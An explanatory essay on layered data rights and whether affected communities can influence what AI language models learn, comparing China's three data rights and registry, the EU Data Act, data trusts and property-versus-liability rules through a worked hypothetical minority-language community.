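# Data rights and who decides what AI models learn: China's three data rights, the EU Data Act and data trusts compared

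## Start with the group, its data and the stage of training

Data rights are legal powers to keep data, process it, pass it on, obtain a copy of it or stop others from using it. They matter for artificial intelligence because large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from data, most of which is text that people wrote for other purposes. In recent years, lawmakers in China and the European Union have given different parties different rights over the same data, with no single owner. This arrangement is called layered data rights.

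The hard question about these systems is whether they give an affected group a real say over what AI models learn, and so over the values the models show. An affected group is the people whose data a model learns from, or whom the model describes or affects, even if they supplied no data.

Suppose a hypothetical but ordinary community of 50,000 people speaks a minority language. It has 5,000 hours of radio recordings and 30 million words of forum posts and Wikipedia articles, and its farmers drive 2,000 connected tractors that send readings to the manufacturer. The community wants AI developers to leave certain recordings out of training, and it wants their models to describe its customs accurately. A law that helps it keep recordings out of training may do nothing to make the models' descriptions more accurate.

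### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. A program splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. After trillions of predictions, the model writes fluently and has absorbed much of what the text contains, including attitudes as well as facts.

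*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls, with a big set of academic papers mixed in. Next came 100 billion tokens heavy in code, mathematics and question-answering, and then a shorter run on long documents. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss project that pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The project dropped pages from sites whose robots.txt file, a notice to web crawlers about what they may collect, blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if an older crawl had already collected those pages. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. Whoever runs a website controls that file. For the community's posts, that is the forum's operator, and for its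 Wikipedia articles, it is the foundation that hosts Wikipedia.

The community's 30 million words are about 40 million tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, which is between the sizes of those two models' training corpora, that is 0.0004%, or one token in 250,000. This counts only written text. A text model can learn from recordings only if somebody transcribes them, and 5,000 hours of uninterrupted speech at 150 words a minute would add 45 million words, more than everything the community has written online.

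Post-training follows pretraining and consists of smaller stages in which example answers and preference judgments shape how the model responds. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens in post-training and SmolLM3, another open model, used 37.5 billion. Each figure is under 1% of the tokens the same model used in pretraining.

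This stage usually starts with example answers. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good response, and train the model to make that response more likely. The Apertus mixture has about 4.2 million such pairs, covering code, mathematics, finance and conversation in many languages. About 47,000 of them are in Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers and the closest real counterpart to the invented community. Romansh makes up about 1% of the example answers because the developers decided to make data for it; a web crawl would have given it a far smaller share. The Romansh pairs consist of dictionary translations, translated sentences and exercises in telling regional varieties apart, so they teach the language but little about customs.

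The next stage uses preference judgments. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones, especially where a program can check the result.

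Some developers also use written rules of behaviour in training. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses the document to generate training data: conversations where the rules might matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic researchers have also experimented with machine-written documents that imitate pretraining text. The company acknowledges that training does not always produce the behaviour it intends.

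Hernández-Cano and colleagues did something similar in the open. They drafted a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. Another model rated answers to controversial questions from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and those ratings steered the training. The team also polled 163 Swiss residents on the articles, and 97.3% of the answers that took a side were in favour. This is a better effort than most developers have made, but the residents were polled on a finished draft, and the sample was too small to show what a linguistic minority inside Switzerland thinks.

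Data rights are hard to apply to training on written rules, because the material that shapes the model is a document the developer wrote, plus text a model generated from it. The community may have supplied none of this material, in which case a right over its recordings would not apply.

### What counts as a model's values

Here, "model values" means the stances and priorities that a model consistently shows in its answers and actions when researchers test it. The legal question does not depend on whether a machine can have values at all, which is a long-running debate.

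Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Value Drifts* from 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven topics. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", where a "yes" counts as opposing immigration. The test excludes factual questions, such as "What is the current immigration rate?" The model answers each question five times. A second model, GPT-4o, then estimates how likely each answer is to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Averaging these estimates over all the questions on a topic gives the model's value on that topic. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

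Another method compares a model's answers with those of groups of people. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree and counted how often a model gave each majority's answer. If a model gives the Democratic majority's answer to 120 questions and the Republican majority's to 80, its score is 120 divided by 200, or 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no lean either way. They acknowledge that a majority answer hides disagreement within a group. That would be a serious problem for a community of 50,000 whose elders and young people may want different things.

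Both tests record what a model writes when asked directly. A model could score as perfectly neutral on them and still treat the community's customs as a curiosity when a teacher asks it for a lesson plan. Neither test has a question about the community, so its members would have to write their own. Their second wish, accurate description, would need two kinds of question, because a model may get the facts right without a fair tone, or the reverse. "When does the community hold its spring festival?" tests knowledge, while "Should the community's children have their lessons in its language?" brings out a stance.

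Researchers are still working out which stage of training sets these values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the example answers generally set them, but in the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), differences from pretraining remained after identical post-training.

### Who is in the affected group

Some members of the community supplied data, such as the broadcasters who spoke on air, the forum users who wrote posts and the farmers who drove the tractors. Others supplied none but are described in it, like the elder whose ceremony a visitor wrote up on Wikipedia. Outsiders can write much of a small language's Wikipedia, sometimes by machine translation, so "the community's articles" may include many that no member wrote. Some people neither supplied data nor appear in it. A teenager who reads in a chatbot's answer that the language is dying belongs to the affected group as much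 as the broadcasters do.

Discussion of training data tends to focus on the suppliers. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) divide the field into creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users, and find that creators have little control over what happens to their work. The elder is in none of these groups unless he also writes or uses a chatbot. In *数据分层确权的法理构造*, an article on layered data rights, the Chinese legal scholar Shi Jianzhong (2025) separates the people whom data is about from those who collect or process it, which includes the elder but still leaves out the teenager.

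Even the people who supply the data are often not paid when it is sold. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that only 7 of 24 major deals for training data paid the people who had made it. Reddit receives about $60 million a year from Google for its users' posts, and the users receive nothing. The operator of the community's forum could sign a similar contract if its terms of service allow.

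### Why lawmakers divided the rights

Ownership fits data badly mainly because many parties can hold the same data at once. If a tractor's readings go to ten companies, the farmer can still keep a copy, but a farmer who sells the tractor no longer has it. *What is data ownership* (Graux, 2024), a study for the EU's data portal, explains that ownership is useful for physical goods because one person's possession excludes everyone else's. Most EU member states therefore do not extend civil-law ownership to data, though a minority view holds that people can own intangible things too.

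Lawmakers gave much the same reason. An official of the commission that led the drafting of China's main policy on data rights told the Xinhua reporter Pan Jie (2022) that data can be copied without limit at almost no cost, and that this challenges traditional property rules. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which governs data from connected devices, opens with the observation that people can reuse data any number of times without loss of quality or quantity. EU lawmakers also cited fairness. At least two parties produce a device's data, the manufacturer who designed it and the user who runs it, so the lawmakers preferred to assign rights of access and use rather than give either party exclusive control.

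"Without loss" needs qualifying. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data can lose usefulness through overuse, for instance when test questions leak into training text. The community is concerned with a different loss, because after a developer copies a recording of a private ceremony, the archive's copy is intact but the community can no longer decide who hears the recording.

The purpose behind the division matters at least as much to an affected group. Ning Yuan (2023), in *从数据生产到数据流通*, an article on how data gets from production into circulation, reads China's separation of rights as a way to get data moving, which leaves open who holds which legal right to begin with. EU lawmakers also wanted more sharing, while a community that wants some recordings left out is asking for less. Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, objects to any formal rights in data, arguing that they could only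 be a bundle of separate rights and that so many holders would be able to block use that the data must end up lying idle. That is a fair worry for most data, but the community hopes the recordings of the ceremony will lie idle.

### Four questions to ask of any data right

The same four questions apply to every regime, whatever the law calls the right.

1. Who may exercise the right: an individual, a firm or the group?
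2. Which data and which training stage does it reach?
3. Does it allow refusal, payment or a part in decisions, and does that survive training?
4. Would using it change the model's values?

The first question rules out rights that sound collective but that people can only exercise individually. If forum users can each object only to the use of their own posts, the community has no shared right, and the operator's single contract with a developer may count for more than thousands of individual rights combined.

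The community's archive falls into several legal categories. The OECD's *Rethinking AI data* sorts data under EU law into five regimes: copyrighted content (such as social media posts), open data (such as Wikipedia articles), trade secrets, public-sector data, and personal data, which covers anything about an identifiable person. A forum post that names a neighbour can be both copyrighted content and personal data. Tractor readings come under the Data Act, and also under data protection law if they identify the farmer. The stage of training matters just as much, because a right to keep text out of a web crawl does not cover the example answers that a developer commissions a year later.

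The third question is whether the group can refuse the use of its data, be paid for it, or help draft the charter. Legal theory distinguishes the first two. Timing also matters, because deleting a recording from a developer's files after training does not change the finished model, whose numbers training has already adjusted. A refusal that comes too late needs a further remedy, such as a new training run without the recording, and the law may not provide one.

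The fourth is the easiest to forget, because a right can pass the first three and still fail it. Suppose the community is allowed to withdraw all 30 million words and does so. The corpus shrinks by one token in 250,000. The model then learns about the community's customs only from what outsiders have written, so its descriptions of them may well get worse.

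## Classify the right: veto, price or ban on transfer

The value of a right over data depends on what happens when somebody ignores it. If a developer trains on the community's recordings without asking, a court might order the developer to stop, or only to pay. The standard terms for this difference come from Calabresi and Melamed's 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*.

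Calabresi and Melamed begin with the entitlement, their word for the choice a legal system makes between people whose interests conflict. If one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence, the state has to favour one of them. If it doesn't choose, the stronger or shrewder side wins. With training data, that is usually whoever runs the web crawler.

The state also has to decide how firmly to protect whoever holds the entitlement. A property rule gives the holder a veto, so nobody may take the entitlement unless the holder agrees to the price. Under a liability rule, others may take it if they pay a price that a court or public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer, even between a willing seller and buyer.

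Most things carry more than one kind of protection. A homeowner can turn down any private buyer, has to accept an official price if the government takes the land, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk. Whether a data right is a veto therefore depends on who wants to use the data and for what. A law might let the community block publication of its recordings but give it only a fee when a developer trains on them.

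### The pollution rules, applied to training

Calabresi and Melamed worked out their scheme using an example in which Taney pollutes and Marshall lives next door. Lawyers already knew three ways to settle such a dispute, and Calabresi and Melamed used the scheme to identify a fourth that legal writers had overlooked. Each of the four has a counterpart in AI training.

| Rule | Pollution | Training |
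|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent | Taney may pollute only if Marshall agrees | The developer may train only if the group agrees, at a price the group accepts |
| 2. Set price | Taney may pollute but must pay damages that a court sets | The developer may train without asking, and pays a price that a court or public body sets |
| 3. Free use | Taney may pollute, and Marshall can stop him only by buying him out at Taney's price | The developer may train for nothing, and the group can prevent it only by a deal on the developer's terms |
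| 4. Paid stop | Marshall may stop Taney but must pay him compensation that a court or public body sets | Training is free unless the group pays the developer a set sum to stop |

They defend the paid-stop rule with the example of a factory that burns cheap coal and dirties a wealthy part of town. Its workers earn little, and mostly poor people buy its product. If a court shuts the factory down, the workers suffer for the comfort of the rich, and heavy damages might have the same effect. If the court does nothing, the homeowners may never organise and pay for cleaner coal. Under the paid-stop rule, the homeowners can force the change if they cover its cost.

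In AI training, by contrast, the people who object are usually poorer than the developer, and few people would ask a minority community to compensate a large AI company for leaving its ceremonies out of the training data. But the developer could be a university that trained lawfully on a public archive before anybody objected, and a new training run might cost it a year's budget. Calabresi and Melamed thought the paid-stop rule could also respect the claim of a factory that was there before the houses, and the university has a similar claim.

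Under free use, the group could in theory pay a developer not to copy its posts, but 50,000 people would have to raise the money, and each of them does best by letting the others pay. Marshall also has only one polluting neighbour to deal with, whereas any number of developers can copy the same forum posts, so paying one to stay away does not stop the others.

Calabresi and Melamed argue that if one side could easily buy the entitlement from the other, but the reverse purchase would be very hard, the law should usually give it first to the side that would struggle to buy it. If that turns out to be a mistake, the other side can buy the entitlement. A developer is a single buyer with money, which points towards the consent rule. Where bargaining is expensive in both directions, Calabresi and Melamed expect the law to use fixed prices instead.

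### Bans on transfer and opt-outs

A ban on transfer takes an option away from the person it protects, and Calabresi and Melamed justify it mainly by the harm a sale can do to third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours lose, and there are too many of them to pool their money and pay him not to sell. The same reasoning applies to recordings of a private ceremony. One cousin with an old cassette could sell a copy to an AI developer for a few hundred dollars, and everyone else who took part would bear the loss. A court could not credibly put a figure on that loss, which is another of their reasons for forbidding a sale instead of taxing it.

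They also describe people who bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The community might vote for a ban in a good year because it expects tempting offers in a bad one.

Calabresi and Melamed observe in a footnote that making one man's freedom inalienable is in many respects the same as giving most other people a right to keep him free. A ban on selling community recordings therefore gives a veto to whoever can lift the ban, which might be an assembly of members, a council of elders or a government ministry. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that the stated reason for a ban can hide a benefit to someone else. In their example, a town bars its residents from selling their right to clean water. This keeps the beaches pleasant for wealthy visitors, but the residents lose the jobs a chemical plant would have brought. Similarly, a ban on all training with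 a community's language might please the elders but leave the young without a chatbot that speaks it.

A ban on sale does not rule out compensation. People are not allowed to sell a kidney, but someone who loses one in a car accident will probably still receive damages. Similarly, the community could be barred from licensing a recording but still be able to claim money from a developer who took it.

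An opt-out, which permits use unless the rightholder objects, combines two of the four rules. It works like free use before the objection and like the consent rule afterwards, since the developer must then leave the material out or make an offer. Unlike under the paid-stop rule, the holder owes the developer no compensation. The consent rule requires the developer to find people and ask them, whereas an opt-out treats people as having agreed unless they learn that the dataset exists, find the right form and object, and they probably have to do this again for the next developer.

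### A thousand people and one dataset

Suppose a dataset holds material from 1,000 people, and each person's material adds $100 to its value to a developer, for a total of $100,000. Being included does $30 of harm to each of 950 people, through lost privacy or annoyance. It does $2,000 of harm to each of the other 50, perhaps because they talked about an illness.

Under the consent rule, suppose it costs $20 to find and ask each of the 1,000 people. The developer spends $20,000 on asking and pays $28,500 to the 950 who accept $30 each. It gets material worth $95,000, so it gains $46,500. The other 50 don't sell, because nobody will pay $2,000 for something worth $100. If asking costs $80 a person, the developer would lose $13,500, so it never starts, and the 950 who would have sold get nothing.

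If a public body instead sets a price of $50 per person, the developer includes everyone, because each person's material brings in $100. The 950 are each $20 better off. The 50 objectors each receive $50 for a harm of $2,000, so together they lose $97,500 after payment. Total harm is $128,500, more than the $100,000 the dataset is worth.

The same calculation works for the other rules. For the opt-out, assume that objecting takes $40 worth of time and that everyone knows about the dataset. For the paid stop, assume a person can remove their own material by paying the developer the $100 it would have earned from that material, with no other costs.

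| Rule | Developer | The 950 | The 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, $20 to ask each person | +$46,500 | $0 | $0 | +$46,500 |
| Consent, $80 to ask each person | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Set price of $50 | +$50,000 | +$19,000 | −$97,500 | −$28,500 |
| Free use | +$100,000 | −$28,500 | −$100,000 | −$28,500 |
| Opt-out, $40 to object | +$95,000 | −$28,500 | −$2,000 | +$64,500 |
| Paid stop at $100 | +$100,000 | −$28,500 | −$5,000 | +$66,500 |

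The set price and free use produce the same total because the same people end up in the dataset and the payment only transfers money. The paid stop produces the highest total, but under it 50 people each pay $100 to keep a company from training on their medical histories. People are right to object to that, and Calabresi and Melamed leave room for the objection by treating the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as separate grounds for choosing a rule.

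The opt-out's good result depends on every objector knowing about it. The total falls by $1,860 for each objector who never hears of it, and drops below zero once 35 of the 50 haven't heard. It seems more likely than not that at least that many will miss it when the group has many elderly members and the dataset has a dull technical name.

Under all these rules, the developer alone decides what the model is taught. People can at most keep their own material out of the dataset or collect money for it.

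### When a price beats a veto

Calabresi and Melamed's usual reason for a set price is that bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everybody. In their example, 1,000 owners each hold one parcel of a tract and value it at $8,000, and the neighbouring town would pay $10 million to turn the tract into a park. A sale would leave a gain of $2 million to divide, but any owner can hold out for a larger share, and if enough do, the town never gets its park. Governments therefore take land at an official price. The drawback is that an owner who is sentimentally attached to a parcel gets no more than anyone else.

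Unlike a park, which is made worse by missing plots, the dataset keeps 95% of its value without the 50 objectors, so no single person can demand an inflated price by refusing. This weakens the holdout argument for a set price and leaves the cost of asking everyone for permission as the main one. Software can reduce that cost, but it can't easily identify a voice in the background of a 1987 radio broadcast. Holdouts could still be a problem for a small language if one archive has nearly all the recorded speech.

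*Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) is an influential defence of set prices (liability rules) over vetoes (property rules). It shows that liability rules do better for some important harms to outsiders, even when a court has only limited information about the harm. The court can charge the average harm and let the party causing it, who knows its own gain, decide whether to go ahead.

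In the example, average harm is $128.50 a person. A developer facing that price would leave everyone out, because including them would lose $28,500. If the same material were worth $200,000, the developer would include everyone and earn $71,500 after payment, and the set price would beat the consent rule whenever asking costs more than $90 a head. But paying everyone the average would in effect transfer money from the 50 people with the strongest objections to the other 950. The 950 would each receive $98.50 more than their harm, $93,575 in all, and the 50 would together receive $93,575 less than theirs.

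Kaplow and Shavell explain why the law generally sets prices for pollution and road accidents but gives people a veto when somebody wants to take their possessions. Copying the ceremony recordings out of an archive looks like taking a possession, even though the archive keeps its copy. A model that tells thousands of schoolchildren something false about the community looks more like pollution, because the harm spreads across people whom nobody could have asked in advance. The community may therefore need one rule for keeping certain recordings out and another for having its customs described accurately.

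The economist Joshua Gans applies the argument for prices to AI in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He models many creators facing one AI provider, with too much content to license in advance. The provider trains on everything. Some users then get from the AI what they would have bought from a creator, and any creator whose loss exceeds a threshold may sue for lost profits. In the model, this gives creators more reason to invest in good work than having no copyright, and gives the provider more reason to invest in training than the traditional regimes. But the only injury in the model is a lost sale, so the best outcome for society always uses all the content, and a community that never sold its ceremony has no lost profits to claim.

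### Rightholders who set their own prices

The choice between a veto and a price is less stark if veto holders can turn their vetoes into prices themselves. *Contracting into liability rules* (Merges, 1996) examines how they do this in copyright and patents. Businesses that repeatedly need one another's permission get tired of negotiating each licence, so they set up a collective body to license everyone's rights as a package. ASCAP, for example, licenses the music of many American songwriters. Members give up their individual vetoes, but an organisation they created sets the price, rather than a court.

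A body of this kind could make the deal that failed at $80 a person worthwhile. Suppose it asks each of the 1,000 people once, records who refuses, and licenses the rest to every developer on the same terms. Two developers who each value the material at $100,000 would together gain $133,000 after paying the 950 people who agree. Subtracting the $80,000 cost of asking leaves $53,000.

How the body treats refusals matters as much as the price it sets. If it lets a majority license everyone's material at $100 each, the 950 gain $70 apiece and the 50 lose $1,900 apiece, for a net loss, again, of $28,500. The collective would override those 50 members much as a court would. A community could split in the same way if its young people want their language in every chatbot and its elders do not.

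Readers of Merges concluded that a veto granted by mistake is easier to fix than a badly set price, because owners with a veto can negotiate a price, while a bad price seemed to leave everyone stuck with it. Mark Lemley's *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) disputes this, showing that parties also bargain their way out of inefficient set prices. That mainly helps parties with something to bargain with, such as a record company that can withhold next year's songs. The forum's users have less leverage because they have already posted their content.

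### People outside the deal

All of this assumes that people are harmed only by the use of their own data, so in the example the 50 objectors avoid harm by refusing. But the other 950 come from the same villages and follow the same customs, so a model trained on their data also picks up a good deal about the 50. If the objectors mind the model having any information about the ceremony, refusing doesn't protect them. Under the consent rule, the developer still earns its $46,500 and the 50 still lose $100,000, for a net loss of $53,500.

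Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave, and can then apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features. She calls these connections among similar people horizontal relations, as opposed to the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data. She criticises both reforms that would give people ownership of their data and reforms that would strengthen individual control for the sake of dignity, because they reduce a shared interest to individual claims and give no voice to people who supplied no data. She proposes democratic institutions that would decide what data companies may collect and for which purposes.

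Viljoen was writing about platform companies, which sort people in order to predict and influence them. Developers can train a language model without setting out to study the community, but the effect on the teenager who reads that the language is dying is similar. She never had a contract to refuse, and even the strictest consent rule would not give her one.

The democratic remedy has a weak point for a group of 50,000 people, because it doesn't settle which democratic body should decide. A national parliament might represent the interests of the whole population well and still outvote the group on every question its members care about. Calabresi and Melamed's scheme remains useful because a democratic body also has to be given either a veto or a weaker right.

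### A simulated market for hospital data

Real data deals are mostly private, so evidence on which rule works best is scarce. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, therefore built an artificial market in which Chinese hospitals sell patient data to AI companies. They started with fieldwork from 2022 to 2025, including more than thirty interviews and a period inside the research institute of the Shanghai Data Exchange, a state-backed marketplace. They found few completed deals for sensitive data, largely because hospitals feared being blamed if anything went wrong.

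To quantify such observations, Zhang and Zhu asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to play a hospital director or a company's head of data purchasing. Each simulated person made 24 choices. The director, for example, saw an offered price, the size of the dataset, the level of risk and the strictness of enforcement, and answered "sell" or "do not sell". They used the answers to estimate how much each factor affected the decision.

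They then divided China into 14,526 hexagonal cells and placed hospitals and AI companies roughly where the real ones are. In each round, a company approaches the hospital whose data it values most, the hospital picks the highest bidder, and they settle on a price between their two limits. Heavy trade in an area brings stricter enforcement, which makes hospitals there more reluctant to sell. They measure welfare as the gains of buyers and sellers minus any harm that neither pays for.

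When hospitals bear all the liability, average welfare is 1.787 on the simulation's scale. Requiring informed consent lowers it by 1.517, or 85%, because most of the trade disappears. Shielding hospitals from liability for harm increases both trade and uncompensated harm, and welfare does not change significantly. Shifting all the risk of harm to the buyer raises welfare by 0.305, or about 16%. Zhang and Zhu conclude that welfare is highest when the buyer bears this liability, because the buyer controls the safeguards once the data has changed hands.

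The finding against consent is large, but the finding for buyer liability is rather fragile. The 0.305 gain is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it is no longer distinguishable from zero if the buyer also shares the regulator's penalties. The simulation also doesn't test the explanation, because a simulated buyer who bears more risk bids less for the data and installs no safeguards.

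A deeper problem with the result on consent is that the simulated market contains no patients. The model excludes hospitals that lack consent, so a patient's refusal appears only as a lost sale. Risk has three levels that depend on the size of the dataset, so the model leaves out how much individual patients object, such as one whose objection is worth $2,000. The accounting also treats harm after consent as a cost to outsiders, although a patient who agreed to a deal may have been willing to accept that harm.

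Zhang and Zhu checked their modelled market against the real one. Trade in the model clusters along the coast, as it does in China, and 3.58% of it passes through official exchanges, close to an outside estimate of under 4%. That is decent evidence about where and how much people trade, but it cannot validate a welfare figure that leaves out the people in the records.

Even so, buyer liability could help an affected group in a way the simulation was not designed to capture. If the law let people sue the developer over what its model does, those who supplied no data, including the teenager, could also claim for harm. They would still have to prove a harm that a court recognises, and if they won they would receive only money.

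### Being paid and having a say

If a developer set aside $1 billion for everyone whose text it used in a ten-trillion-token corpus and divided it by tokens, the community's 30 million words would earn about $4,000, or eight cents per member. A price per person, as in the example, could bring in far more, but developers have little reason to offer one voluntarily. Compulsory licences, under which the law sets the terms, could use either method.

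Commercial rightholders also seem not to regard payment as a full substitute for control. *Super-Statutory Contracting* examines copyright owners who are legally entitled only to a set price but negotiated private deals for more protection than the law required. The article emphasizes "perceived control", the owner's impression of being able to refuse permission or name a price. That impression may satisfy a record label whose main interest is revenue, but it would be a poor result for a community that wants the model to stop calling its funeral rites a folk festival.

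A veto can sometimes give a community influence over how a model is built. A group that can refuse to license its data can set conditions other than money. It might license its forum posts on condition that its own members write some of the example answers and test the model before release. Whether the developer accepts depends on how badly it needs the data. A company building a general chatbot can drop the community's text without noticing a difference, but a company or university that wants its model to speak the community's language has few other sources, so the community's bargaining position is strong. A right to a set price gives no such leverage, because the developer can pay and go ahead.

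Many post-training decisions involve no data from the community, so it can't influence them by withholding data. The vote is a better legal model for a say in those decisions. Calabresi and Melamed suggest in a footnote that one reason states give people votes instead of money is that nobody can say today what a vote's future benefits will be worth, so no sum would reliably replace it. They add that selling votes is perhaps banned because one person's vote is worth less if another can accumulate more. Similarly, nobody knows what the next generation of models will do in the community's schools and clinics, so a fee agreed now could prove badly wrong in five years. And if members could sell their seats on a panel that reviews a model, the developer would be the obvious buyer. A real say would therefore probably have to be inalienable.

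It would also need some force behind it. Nothing obliged the Swiss developers to change their charter after they polled residents on it.

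## Check China's three data rights

China's government has written layered data rights into national policy and now has a registry for them. In December 2022, the CCP Central Committee and State Council (2022), the ruling party's leadership and the country's cabinet, issued the policy as *Opinions on Constructing a Basic System for Data*. Lawyers call it the Data Twenty Measures, after its twenty points. It does not have the force of a statute, and several of its points commit officials only to "explore" an idea.

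The third point distinguishes three rights. The holding right lets a party keep data, the use right lets it process the data for its own purposes, and the operation right lets it provide the data to others. *数据也有“身份证”了* (CCTV News, 2026), a report on the new registry, gives the example of a carmaker that has all three rights to the data it lawfully collects on its production schedules and parts purchases. If the carmaker lets a bank analyse the data to decide on a loan, the bank gets a use right. If it authorises a broker to sell the data, the broker gets an operation right. Luan Jie, who heads the policy department of the National Data Administration, told CCTV that several parties can have the same use right at once.

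### Land reform without the village

China modeled its separation of data rights on a farmland reform with the same Chinese name (三权分置). *Three land rights separation*, a short briefing by the research firm China Policy, describes how the reform splits the rights over collective farmland into ownership, contract and use. The village collective owns the land, households hold contracts for plots, and a household can pass the use of its plot to a professional operator. Policymakers hoped that clear legal terms would help villagers move to the cities and open the way for corporate farming.

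In *Data Property Rights* (2023), the law professor Shen Weixing separates ownership of data from usufruct, the right to use and profit from something that belongs to someone else. He treats holding, use and operation as forms that the usufruct takes at different stages.

The Central Committee and State Council adopted the three rights without assigning anyone ownership of the data. For an affected group, this is the most important difference from the land reform, in which a collective owns the land and everyone else's rights derive from that ownership. If officials had copied the whole structure, the community of 50,000 might have owned its recordings collectively, and a developer would have needed a use right from the community.

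Ownership fits data poorly, and there are other decent reasons for leaving it out. *Exploring the Paradigm of Enterprise Data Protection* (2025), by legal scholars at Linyi and Wuhan universities, argues that giving any one party exclusive control would sharpen conflicts among everyone with a stake in a dataset. Collective ownership is also hard to define in law. China Policy lists a clear legal definition of the rural collective, and of each household's stake in it, among the goals policymakers were still working towards. A language community spread over several counties would be harder to define than a village.

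### Copies for data sources, and a trustee nobody has appointed

The Data Twenty Measures also provide for "data sources", the people and firms whose activity generates the data. Officials are to guarantee their rights to "obtain, copy, and transfer the data they generate". For the community, this would mean that a forum user could get a copy of her posts and take it elsewhere, but she could not stop the operator from using its own copy. The same point of the policy protects the operator's independent control over data it lawfully holds. Data may circulate with informed consent or on some other legal ground.

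Even the right to a copy is hard to enforce. Bird & Bird's newsletter *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court, in published answers to legal questions, ruled out direct lawsuits by individuals seeking to access or copy their personal information.

The most promising clause for an affected group is in the sixth point, which proposes that trustees representing individuals' interests supervise how firms collect, process and use personal data. They could read contracts and inspect datasets for people who have no time to do so. Nobody appears to have appointed such a trustee in the four years since the proposal.

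Chinese legal scholars are still discussing who the trustee should be. Feng Guo and Yan Haoyu start from the clause in *数据受托人信义义务的理论阐释与制度进路* (2024), an article on trustees' duties, but they would make the firm that processes the data the trustee. People would have a stronger claim against the firm because it would owe them a trustee's duties, but no separate body would oversee it. Xu Yi and Luo Rongrong (2025), in *数据信托受托人的适格主体研究*, argue that traditional trust companies cannot fill the role in their current form. They propose specialist departments inside those companies and would also admit data exchanges and qualified technology firms. An exchange that makes its money from data sales would have a conflict of interest when people want less of their data sold. In July 2026, Xu Huageng (2026) was still working out the legal conditions and technical structure that a Chinese data trust would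 need, in *面向人工智能的数据信托体系构建*, an article on data trusts for AI.

Real sales of personal data have relied on individual consent instead. *Unprecedented first data trading involving personal data in China*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a sale on the Guiyang exchange. The seller, Hao Huo, obtained people's consent to use their résumés, let them restrict further processing by deleting the résumé or switching off a function, and promised them part of the profits. Those terms were better than what Reddit's users got, but each person still had to judge the deal alone.

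The policy's rule on income is that "those who invest and contribute are the ones who benefit", for example through dividends or commissions. A community that contributes one token in 250,000 would get very little under this rule. The policy also directs the government to pay more attention to relatively disadvantaged groups, but officials have not set a sum or procedure for this.

### What each party may register

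On 4 July 2026, the National Data Administration issued trial guidelines for registering data property rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), which set out a working procedure for the three rights. The trade news service MLex reports in *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) that the registry is meant to reduce repeated compliance checks and make data trading cheaper. The registry began its trial run on 11 September.

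Registration is voluntary. Anyone from an individual to an unincorporated organisation may apply, and the registry checks that the description is accurate, that the source is lawful and that the applicant's rights are clear. Article 21 sets out who may register what. In the example, it would work roughly like this:

| Applicant | Data | Rights the applicant may register |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor manufacturer | Readings it lawfully collects | Holding, use, operation |
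| Farmer whose contract lets the manufacturer collect the readings | The readings the farmer obtains | Holding, use, operation |
| Forum user | Her own posts | Holding, use, operation |
| Forum operator | Posts it lawfully collects in running the forum | Holding, use, operation |
| AI developer with a web crawler | Public posts | Holding and use; operation only for certain products |
| Archive and developer that pool data without a clear contract | The pooled data | Holding and use for each; operation only if the other agrees |
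| Company that the archive hires to transcribe recordings | Recordings and transcripts | None, unless a law or the contract provides otherwise |

One forum post can therefore produce three sets of rights, for the woman who wrote it, the operator who stores it and the developer who copied it. The guidelines expressly allow several parties to hold the same right over the same data without excluding one another. An elder described in the post neither wrote nor collected it. He could save a copy and perhaps register that copy, but this would not affect anyone else's.

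The developer's row matters most for pretraining. A crawler operator may register holding and use rights over public data if the crawler does not break into a network, disrupt the service, defeat effective technical protections or harm the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The operator does not need permission from the people who wrote the posts. It is less clear whether the crawler may ignore a robots.txt file. The file probably does not count as a technical protection, because a crawler can ignore it without defeating anything, but the registry could disagree. Wang Yunshan of the *People's Daily* reports in *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施* (2026) that experts still have to work out detailed standards for reviewing scraped data.

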